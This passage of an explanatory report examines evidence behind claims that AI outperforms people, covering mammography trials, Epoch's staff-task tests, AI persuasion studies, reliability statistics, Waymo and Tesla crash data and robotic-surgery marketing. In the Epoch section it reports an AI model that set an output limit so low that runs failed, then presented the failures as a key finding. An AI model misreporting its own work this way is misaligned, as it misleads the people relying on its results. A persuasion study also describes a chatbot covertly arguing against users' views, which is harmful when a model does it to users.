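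| Claim | What MASAI shows |
|---|---|
| Radiologists using AI detect a larger share of cancers than two radiologists without it | Supported |
| They do so without more false alarms | Supported |
| They need to do less reading | Supported |
| Interval cancers are not more than 20% more common with AI | Supported, narrowly |
| AI reduces interval cancers | Not established |
| AI-supported screening saves more lives | Not measured |
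| AI reads mammograms better than radiologists do | Not tested |

Radiologists read the scans in both groups, so the trial supports a claim about using software to determine how much human attention each scan gets, but not a claim that AI outperforms radiologists.

Some coverage went further, with ecancer writing that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) also reported that AI had reduced interval cancers, while quoting Gommers and colleagues' statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority". If the true rates were those observed, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The size of such a trial is a good reason to accept non-inferiority as the main test, but it does not justify reporting the 12% as a finding.

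### Office work at Epoch

Outside medicine, Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project and drafting a short article. Staff graded the output against the standards they apply to each other's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

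An error early in a task can spoil the rest. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This work might still have scored well on a benchmark with separate marks for writing the code, running it and describing the results.

A model can also score well on average and still fail many whole tasks. If a job has ten requirements and the model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

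In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, and again none met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but on the staff tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, so the index would have been little help in choosing between them for this kind of work. However, eleven tasks at one small organisation are a narrow sample, and its staff were judging their own possible replacements.

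Practical performance can also improve quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that this rate rose from 2.5% for the best system at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which already has successors. A finding that better test scores do not yet mean better results in practice may be out of date within months.

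### Persuasion inside and outside experiments

Studies of persuasion show most clearly that an effect found in an experiment can nearly vanish in ordinary use. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for political positions in text chats with paid volunteers, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points more than 19 professional canvassers.

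The human side of this comparison is unusually strong because the debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still outperformed them after it had coached them, but it only tied with the coached debaters when it was limited to human speed and message length. It normally wrote 294 words per message and the debaters 54, so its advantage seems to come largely from how much information it can deliver. That advantage may not carry over to doorstep conversations, where nobody can speak several times faster than usual.

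The group also measured donations. After a chat with AI or a canvasser about the charity Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers by 6.6 pence. A donation is better evidence than a stated opinion, although giving away part of an unexpected bonus is easier than signing up for a monthly payment. About four and a half months later, the group detected neither effect when people made a new donation decision. The AI's effect on political opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

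Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 American voters, let them get used to the chatbot for four weeks, and then randomly assigned some to a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. In the same study, a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points.

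Part of the reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Among people assigned to the persuasive version, 40% never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. The persuasive version raised the share of people who heard its argument by 51 percentage points. If the argument had moved each of those additional people as much as the open conversation did, the average effect would have been about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36), five times what the researchers found. So the argument also had a much weaker effect on the people who did hear it. It was typically made in passing, in 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat.

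The two studies are consistent, since Velez and colleagues also found that AI is very persuasive in a direct conversation. Outside that setting, people did not give the chatbot the attention of someone paid to discuss a chosen topic. The result may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions restrained and did not train the model to persuade. But people who had the persuasive version still rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which suggests that a company that pushed harder could lose users.

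### When a simulated result deserves weight

Waiting for evidence from practice also has drawbacks. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026. If AI-supported screening prevents deaths, women elsewhere went without that benefit in the meantime. Requiring a trial of every new program would also leave hospitals using older ones.

Test scores are the strongest evidence of practical results when the test measures the desired result directly. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, so a system that produces a valid proof has succeeded at that task, regardless of how well it does at others. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its study because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that work. They didn't need a trial because anyone can look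 at a chart and reject a bad one.

Such checking has to be quick and complete. A doctor can compare a discharge summary with the patient's record, but it takes longer to notice an omission than a false statement. Nobody can tell on the day of the scan whether a woman whose mammogram looks clear will have cancer a year later.

The size of an advantage matters too. In its 2026 test, Microsoft's diagnostic system beat generalists who had reference works by 47 percentage points. If we use the earlier invented shares for acceptance, change of treatment and benefit, that lead would help almost five in every 100 patients with such difficult cases, while a lead of 2 points would help one in 500. So a large simulated advantage is a good reason to start a trial quickly, and perhaps to let doctors use the system as a second opinion while the trial runs.

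Simulation can also keep a finished trial useful after the software changes. When a company updates a mammography program, researchers can run the old and new versions on stored scans from women whose later health they know. Within weeks they could see whether the new version flags at least as many of the cancers that appeared after the scans. They would still need evidence from working radiologists on whether a different pattern of alarms changes how carefully they look at scans.

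## How much data a claim of reliability needs

A collection of stored scans may contain hundreds of common cancers and only a few of a rare, fast-growing kind. A program could read the collection better than most radiologists and still miss the fast-growing cancers, which kill soonest. It would perform well on average but would not be reliable, because reliability depends on how rarely a system fails badly.

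Imagine 100,000 patients, of whom 100 have a deadly condition that looks harmless at first.

| | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes among 99,900 ordinary patients | 4,995 (5%) | 1,998 (2%) |
| Missed among 100 deadly conditions | 10 (10%) | 40 (40%) |
| All mistakes | 5,005 | 2,038 |

The AI makes less than half as many mistakes as the doctors but misses 30 more cases of the deadly condition. A test on 1,000 of these patients would include about one with that condition, so the developer could truthfully report a much lower error rate without learning about the problem.

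### The rule of three

A system that has never failed in testing may still fail in use. If each trial has a chance *p* of failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a run without failures would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A hundred trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 3%. The exact equation is better for very short runs. By that equation, the eight gallbladder tests that the robot SRT-H completed without help are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%.

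Each failure increases the number of trials needed. The 3 becomes 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two, so after two failures a developer needs about 63,000 trials to support the same claim. The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure, which the record of device reports gives little reason to expect.

### Comparing two small risks

A superiority claim needs more data than this, because it compares two rates. For a trial with two equal groups, the usual formula is:

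**patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who die in each group. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If an AI system cuts deaths from 0.10% to 0.05%, the calculation is:

**7.84 × 0.0015 ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 47,000 patients per group**

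Even with 94,000 patients, the researchers would expect only about 47 deaths in one group and 24 in the other. Smaller benefits quickly become impractical to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the death rates. Detecting a fall from 0.10% to 0.075% would require about 219,000 patients per group.

Trials that measure common outcomes need far fewer patients. A trial could detect a fall in the diagnostic error rate from 20% to 10% with about 200 patients per group, which helps explain why studies of AI measure accuracy much more often than deaths.

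### Choosing a non-inferiority margin

Sometimes a developer wants to claim only that a system is no worse than doctors, perhaps because it is cheaper or faster. The meaning of that claim depends on the non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse the system can be and still pass.

To set the margin, researchers usually estimate from earlier trials how much the existing method achieves compared with doing nothing, and then decide how much of that benefit patients could reasonably give up for the new method's advantages. If the existing treatment saves at least 4 lives in every 100 patients, a treatment that is worse than nothing could pass with a margin of 5 lives. A margin of 2 would keep at least half the benefit. Whether half is enough is a value judgement, so researchers should publish the margin and their reasons before they see any results.

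A margin that looks strict can still be too loose for the claim to mean much. If 0.10% of patients normally die, a margin of one percentage point allows a death rate of 1.1%, eleven times the usual rate. By the rule of three, a system could meet that margin with no deaths in about 270 patients. A system with a death rate of 0.5%, five times the usual rate, would have a one-in-four chance of passing.

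A relative margin avoids this problem. The Swedish mammography trial, for example, allowed at most 20% more interval cancers. But testing a 20% margin on a death rate of 0.10% would take about 390,000 patients per group, so developers have a strong incentive to choose a looser margin or a more common outcome.

Small declines can also add up across software updates. If each new version only has to be within 2 percentage points of the last one, the fifth update could be 10 points worse than the original, even though every version passed. Developers can prevent this by comparing each version with the original human benchmark.

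### Copies of one model share its faults

These calculations assume independent trials, but cases from one hospital resemble each other, because they come from the same scanners and similar patients. Statisticians measure how much information this costs with the design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

In this formula, *m* is the number of cases from each hospital and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike their results are. A *ρ* of 0 means they are no more alike than results from different hospitals, and 1 means they are identical. With 100 cases per hospital and a *ρ* of only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. A test on 30,000 scans from 300 hospitals would then give about as much information as 5,000 independent scans. If the test found no failures, it would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,700, rather than the 1 in 10,000 for 30,000 independent scans.

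Adding hospitals reduces this problem, but it doesn't help with a fault that appears only in circumstances the test left out. Every copy of the model will have that fault. Suppose each of 4,000 human drivers has a 1% chance of misreading a new kind of road sign. About 40 will misread it, and the number will almost certainly be between 25 and 55. If 4,000 cars run one program that has a 1% chance of misreading the sign, the expected number is also 40, but the actual number will be either none or all 4,000.

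Driverless taxis have had such shared failures. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped where they were and blocked major intersections (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*).

In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways. All of them had the fault, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Three Waymo cars later entered the same construction closure on Highway 101, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). California barred the company from its freeways from 11 November. Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over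 police hand signals. They covered all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Sharing one program also has an advantage, since a company can correct every car at once, which is much faster than retraining 4,000 drivers, but this helps only if the correction works. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations federal investigators are now examining happened after that update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

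Professionals can share mistakes too. Many surgeons adopted minimally invasive surgery for cervical cancer before the LACC trial found that more patients died after it than after open surgery. But some surgeons had kept doing open surgery, and that variety limited the harm and gave researchers something to compare.

### Severity and subgroups

A single overall error rate counts a missed heart attack the same as a misspelt drug name. Researchers can instead weight each mistake by its severity and add up the results. In the example of 100,000 patients, the AI made 2,997 fewer ordinary mistakes but missed 30 more deadly conditions. It therefore does less total harm only if missing a deadly condition is less than about 100 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. People will disagree about the weights, so it is best to publish the number of mistakes at each level of severity and let readers apply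 their own.

A good average can hide a subgroup that does worse. The message *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, sent to a mailing list for safety engineers, warns of "risk transfer", in which harm moves from some people to others. A car that protected its passengers better but hit more cyclists could still reduce total injuries.

A large test may provide little evidence about a small group. If 1% of patients have a certain condition, 30,000 trials without a failure will include about 300 of them. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for that group, a hundred times the bound for patients as a whole. Testing many subgroups also produces false positives, since about one comparison in 20 will look statistically significant by chance.

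### How far a driverless car must drive

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how many miles driverless cars would need to prove themselves. They wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three:

**3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles without a death**

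A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The blog Driverless Future objected that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes raises the figure to 291 million miles, which hardly changes the conclusion.

The 275 million miles would show only that the cars are no more deadly than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars cause 20% fewer deaths, it would take about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing any improvement, and more than 11 billion to have an 80% chance. By the same formula, a non-inferiority test would need fewer miles, about 5 billion for an 80% chance of showing that these cars cause at most 10% more deaths than human drivers.

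Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence on them accumulates faster. Police recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would show a rate at least that low, and that 161 million miles would give an 80% chance of proving a 20% improvement.

Larger improvements are also easier to prove, but the formula becomes unreliable for them. If driverless cars cause 90% fewer deaths, it gives about 70 million miles, which cannot be right because even a perfect record needs 275 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) traces the error to the formula's use of a bell curve, which is inaccurate for very small numbers of crashes. With exact probabilities, a fleet that causes 80% fewer deaths would have an 87% chance of proving that it is safer than human drivers after about 580 million miles. The billions of miles that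 writers often quote therefore apply to modest improvements.

### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles on city streets without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It also publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance. These figures imply the following crash counts.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
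|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |

The difference between three serious crashes and 58 is too large for luck to explain, even though three is a small number. If the human figure is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists cases as "unknown" when it has not obtained the report. Even if it had missed six serious crashes, the reduction would still be 84%.

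Such a comparison depends on an accurate human benchmark. Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Because crashes are more common in dense areas, it gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most.

Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company whose cars also crash once in 100 miles is no worse than those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if its rate were compared with one crash in 200 miles.

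Unreported crashes are harder to correct for, because Waymo must tell the federal road safety agency about every injury crash, while human drivers often don't call the police. The agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by about 47% (1 ÷ 0.68). That national estimate may be wrong for these cities, but without any correction, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which if anything favours the human drivers.

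The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo has no data on how many miles people drive at each hour. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records of human crashes do the same. If a Waymo car stopped oddly and two other drivers hit each other while avoiding it, the comparison would not include that crash.

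### Independent checks

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) handled unreported crashes differently. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They read companies' accounts of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of adding estimated crashes to the human total. For example, they did not count a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot.

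This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The judgements were subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each crash. If they had wrongly excluded as many crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still have been 37% lower than the human rate.

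*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, even though IIHS and Waymo handled unreported crashes differently. The IIHS study still relied on Waymo's count of the miles its cars had driven.

Results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven too little for the figure to be reliable. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different outcomes, and different benchmarks may also explain part of the gap. Teoh and colleagues used average human rates for the whole urban area, while Waymo adjusted for the busier streets its cars use.

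The type of crash also matters. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, presumably because careful driving has less influence on the driver behind.

Critics also question which human drivers are used for comparison. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two standards stricter than the average driver. Waymo uses a simulated driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, prefers a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the situation.

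No one knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol, distraction and tiredness played a part in at most 53.5% of fatal crashes. As a rough check, we can remove the same share of injury crashes from the human benchmark while keeping all the miles. Waymo's cars still have about 62% fewer injury crashes, so their advantage over the average driver probably isn't due only to crashes involving drunk, distracted and tired people.

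Newer cars are another possible explanation, since they have better safety equipment. A study of 25 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's insurance claims with those for human drivers in recent models. Injury claims were 90% lower for Waymo, almost the same as the 92% reduction against all human drivers.

### Deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test separately whether its cars prevent deaths. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only if there were no deaths. By January 2026, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes over about 127 million miles, though Zipper writes that they were not directly responsible for either. With two deaths, the requirement rises to about 580 million miles.

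Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that dividing miles by deaths gives Waymo a worse record than the average American driver. Waymo has had one death per 64 million miles, against about one per 80 million for human drivers. But two deaths are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. The comparison is also unfair to Waymo, because the national figure includes the miles driven by all vehicles, including the others in the crash, while Waymo's figure includes only its own. Raifman agreed that Waymo had not driven enough for clear conclusions.

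Koopman estimated that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. Earlier, when Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. The fleet has since grown so much that the 20-year forecast is out of date, but more miles are still needed.

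The results for serious injuries make it likely that Waymo's cars also prevent deaths on city streets, because many of the same crashes cause both. But a system could avoid common injuries and still have a rare fault that kills. The city results also show little about other roads, as the freeway recalls illustrate. Waymo left freeways out of its comparisons, as did Teoh and colleagues.

### Other objections to Waymo's figures

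Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo mostly drives on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, so comparing it with ordinary human driving is unfair. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, which partly addresses this problem, but it may not match the speed of every street. Liu also wants raw data and controlled experiments. Waymo does publish its crash lists and mileage for other researchers to check, but only Waymo records the mileage.

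Koopman pointed out that around half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, so there are fewer people in the car to injure. This could explain some of the reduction in injuries, but not the similar reduction in crashes that set off airbags, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that safety figures mean little without information on the people who help the cars remotely. An outside auditor found that Waymo's remote assistance follows industry standards. But Waymo's crash record still reflects the performance of the cars and their remote helpers together, so a company with fewer or slower helpers might not match it.

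The most important objection concerns software updates. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major ones, because a bad update could make a safe car dangerous. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions, and argues that splitting them would leave too little data. That is less of a problem for serious injuries. Human drivers have 0.21 such crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark, so about 14 million miles without one would show that a new version is no worse. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would cover that distance in less than a month. Driving 275 million miles without a death would take well over a year, and the company would probably have changed the software again by then.

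Zipper also argues that convenient driverless taxis could increase total driving, and therefore deaths. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo would increase injury crashes overall only if fewer than 18% of its miles replaced human driving. That seems unlikely, but nobody can do the same calculation for deaths yet.

### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla publishes how far its customers drive between crashes while using its driver-assistance software, alongside an average for American drivers. A person supervises the software and can take over, so the figure for Tesla's customers measures the person and the software together. If the software would crash 10 times per million miles on its own, and the driver prevented 95% of those crashes, the two together would crash 0.5 times per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the IIHS study. Without the driver, the software would crash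 more than twice as often as the human drivers in that study.

Supervision can prevent many failures. Companies testing automated cars in California between September 2014 and November 2018 reported that safety drivers took over unexpectedly about once every 23 miles. That technology is long out of date, but because drivers intervened so often, the crash record from those tests could not have shown how the cars would drive alone. Supervision can also fail. IIHS warns that monitoring a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much.

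Tesla's older comparisons for its Autopilot system had two further problems. People used Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile, while the national average covered all roads. Tesla also mainly counted crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, but the national figure was based on police reports, which include many milder crashes. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 1.61 airbag crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark. On those figures, a company whose cars were no safer than human drivers could look about 60% safer by comparing its own airbag crashes with everyone else's police-reported crashes.

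Tesla now also runs driverless taxis, but IIHS reports that no company except Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Joseph Young, an IIHS spokesperson, told Zipper that there was not enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's taxis "to draw any conclusions".

### What can replace sheer volume

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test-driving alone, and called for other methods. One is to count near misses, such as hard braking or driving into a closed lane. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, but a fleet with one near miss every 5,000 miles would have 96 near misses in about 480,000 miles. California's regulator used this kind of evidence when it barred Waymo from freeways. Waymo's cars had driven into closed lanes, but the company reported no resulting injuries or collisions.

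Near misses are surrogate outcomes, and they are useful only if fewer of them means fewer crashes. Counts of hard braking, for example, can overstate the risk if a car brakes hard for every plastic bag, and understate it if the car fails to detect pedestrians and so doesn't brake for them. Researchers therefore need to check which near misses predict crashes, and to check again when the software changes.

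Stress tests create dangerous situations on purpose. If a child runs into the road once in every million miles, a simulator can present that situation 30,000 times in an afternoon. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

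But engineers can test only the situations they think of, and 30,000 variations of one scene all share the simulator's assumptions. Past human crashes also don't cover every situation in which software fails. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of failures by driverless cars happen in situations that are routine for people. Tests based on situations that are hard for human drivers would miss many of these failures.

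Formal proof can cover every case, which no amount of testing can do. Engineers write down a property and the assumptions behind it, then prove mathematically that the program always has that property under those assumptions. They might prove, for example, that a car always brakes in time if its sensors report an obstacle at least 50 metres ahead and the road has a certain grip. The proof would be stronger evidence on that one point than a billion miles of driving without an incident. It would not show that the sensors notice a child in a dark coat, or that the road isn't icy. Engineers also can't prove that a car "drives safely", because that property is too vague.

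Finally, Bayesian methods combine new results with earlier data. Suppose an old version of the software drove 200 million miles without a death, and a new version has driven 100 million without one. If researchers start with no preference among possible death rates, the upper limit of their 95% estimate follows the rule of three:

**upper limit = 3 ÷ (new miles + w × old miles)**

The weight *w* represents how relevant the old version is. Ignoring the old miles (*w* = 0) gives an upper limit of 3 deaths per 100 million miles. Counting them at half weight gives 1.5, and counting them fully gives 1. Koopman's proposal to reset the odometer amounts to *w* = 0, and Waymo's practice of combining all its miles to *w* = 1.

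The right weight for data from before an update depends on what the update changed. A corrected map changes the risks very little, but a new model for recognising pedestrians could change them completely. Developers cannot determine the weight from the data in advance, and a developer who chooses it after seeing the results can make almost any version look safe. Companies could reduce the temptation to do this by fixing the weight before an update and also publishing the upper limit calculated with a weight of 0.

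## How superiority is advertised and what the law requires

Developers can choose both a favourable figure and how to describe it, and most people see only the description. A finding usually first appears in a research paper that explains how the researchers obtained it. Press officers, marketers and journalists then shorten it, often cutting the conditions first. For example, they change "generalists working without textbooks" to "doctors" and "fewer conversions" to "better surgery".

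### Hospital websites

*Robotic Surgery Claims on United States Hospital Websites* (Jin et al., 2011) examined the websites of 400 randomly selected hospitals in June 2010. About 41% of the sites described robotic surgery. Of these, 86% claimed that it was clinically superior and 32% that it controlled cancer better, but only 2% described the group they were comparing it with, and no site mentioned any risks.

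Jin and colleagues found the robot manufacturer's stock images or text on 73% of the sites that described robotic surgery. Martin Makary, one of the researchers, told CMAJ that people tend to read such pages as "the doctor's voice", even though the manufacturer had written many of the unsupported claims.

The figure of 73% counts both images and text, though a photograph of a robot is barely a claim. In *The commercialization of robotic surgery*, Schiavone, Kuo and colleagues (2012) counted the two separately on the websites of 192 larger hospitals that advertised robotic gynaecological surgery. They found the manufacturer's images on 64.1% of the sites and its text on 24.0%. Most hospitals therefore seem to have written their own claims, or at least reworded the manufacturer's. Only 1.6% of the sites discussed complications, and 3.7% discussed cost. Almost half described a comparison group,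 far more than in the earlier study, but the two studies sampled different hospitals and may have counted comparisons differently.

Dr Wright, a surgeon who had performed more than 70 robotic operations, defended the hospitals. He told American Medical News (2012) that most of what they wrote was "not outright lies", although patients might not get the full picture. He expected surgeons to supply the rest when they discussed the operation with the patient. But a patient who has already chosen a hospital for its robot may not hear about the alternatives until late, and from a surgeon who prefers the robot. Intuitive told CMAJ that it could not control how hospitals used its material.

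Even the critics' figures changed as people repeated them. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals exaggerate benefits of robotic surgery* put the share of sites claiming superiority at 89%, not 86%. A later paper by Makary's own group, which KFF Health News quoted, gave the share of hospitals describing robotic surgery as 37%, but that was the share of those hospitals that featured the robot on their homepage. These errors were small, and nobody stood to gain commercially from them.

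### Payments to surgeons

Intuitive also pays many surgeons, mostly for training and education. American device makers must report such payments to the public Open Payments database, so researchers can compare the payments with what surgeons do and write.

Loh, Norton and colleagues (2026), in *Receipt of Industry Payments and Surgeons' Adoption of Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, studied 20,313 surgeons who operated on Medicare patients between 2011 and 2021. Among the 5,933 whom Intuitive paid, robotic surgery rose from 0.8% of their operations before the first payment to 11.6% afterwards. Among surgeons it never paid, the share rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The increase was 9.9 percentage points larger among the paid surgeons (interval 9.3 to 10.6). The share rose from 0.4% to 17.0% among surgeons who received more than $10,000, and from 1.5% to 3.7% among those who received $500 or less.

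The payments may not have caused most of this. When a hospital buys a robot, its surgeons need training, which Intuitive provides. The purchase would explain both the payment and the robotic operations that followed. The researchers could not tell which hospitals owned a robot, but they argue that training costs alone would not explain why larger payments were associated with greater use. However, greater use could also lead to larger payments, because Intuitive would want to hire the surgeons who use the robot most as teachers.

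Published research shows a similar pattern. *Assessment of conflicts of interest in robotic surgical studies* (2017) checked 458 studies from 2015 against the database. In 240 of them (52%), at least one author had received undeclared payments, and 183 of those articles stated that there was no conflict of interest. Studies with undeclared payments from Intuitive had about four times the odds of recommending robotic surgery as studies that declared their funding (odds ratio 4.29, interval 2.55 to 7.21). OR Manager (2025) reports on a review of 52 papers about robotic weight-loss surgery. In the favourable papers, 32% of authors had disclosed their financial ties accurately, compared with 70% in the neutral or unfavourable papers.

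These studies do not prove that money changed anyone's conclusions, because surgeons who already like the robot are more likely both to work with Intuitive and to write favorably about it. *Industry Payments and Sentiments Toward Robotic Surgery Among US Physicians* (Loh, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the effect of payment from existing enthusiasm by comparing 268 physicians' social media posts before and after payment. The best-paid quarter became more positive about robotic surgery, and the other three-quarters did not change. This is better evidence of influence, though the best-paid physicians may also have become more enthusiastic as they gained experience. Whatever the cause, readers need to know about a payment to judge a paper, and in half of the 2015 studies they could not.

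### Warnings from obstetricians and the FDA

In March 2013 James Breeden, then president of the American Congress of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, publicly challenged the marketing of robotic hysterectomy. A study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had just found that the robot added about $2,000 to the cost of each operation and had no significant clinical advantage over ordinary keyhole surgery. According to KFF Health News, the organisation advised reserving the robot for "unusual and complex clinical conditions" in which it had been shown to improve results. It estimated that using robots for every hysterectomy would cost the country an extra $960 million to $1.9 billion a year, which is an upper limit because nobody was proposing to do that.

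In February 2019, the FDA warned patients and surgeons that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of surgical robots for mastectomy, or for preventing or treating cancer. A few months earlier, the LACC trial had found worse survival with minimally invasive surgery for cervical cancer. The FDA explained that its own reviews had generally looked at complications within 30 days. In August 2021, it repeated the warning about mastectomy and added that some researchers were testing robotic mastectomy without the required FDA oversight.

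Surgeons could still legally remove a cancerous prostate with the robot, because the FDA had cleared it for that operation. The clearance did not support a claim that patients' cancer would be less likely to return. In 2010, almost a third of the hospital websites describing robotic surgery made such claims.

### Microsoft's "medical superintelligence"

Microsoft's researchers announced their diagnostic system MAI-DxO in June 2025 under the title *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. The table shows how the comparison with doctors changed from the paper to the headlines.

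| Source | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Research paper, 2025 | 85.5% against 19.9% for 21 generalists working without outside sources |
| Microsoft's announcement, 2025 | "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians" |
| Fortune's headline, 2025 | "four times more accurately than doctors" |
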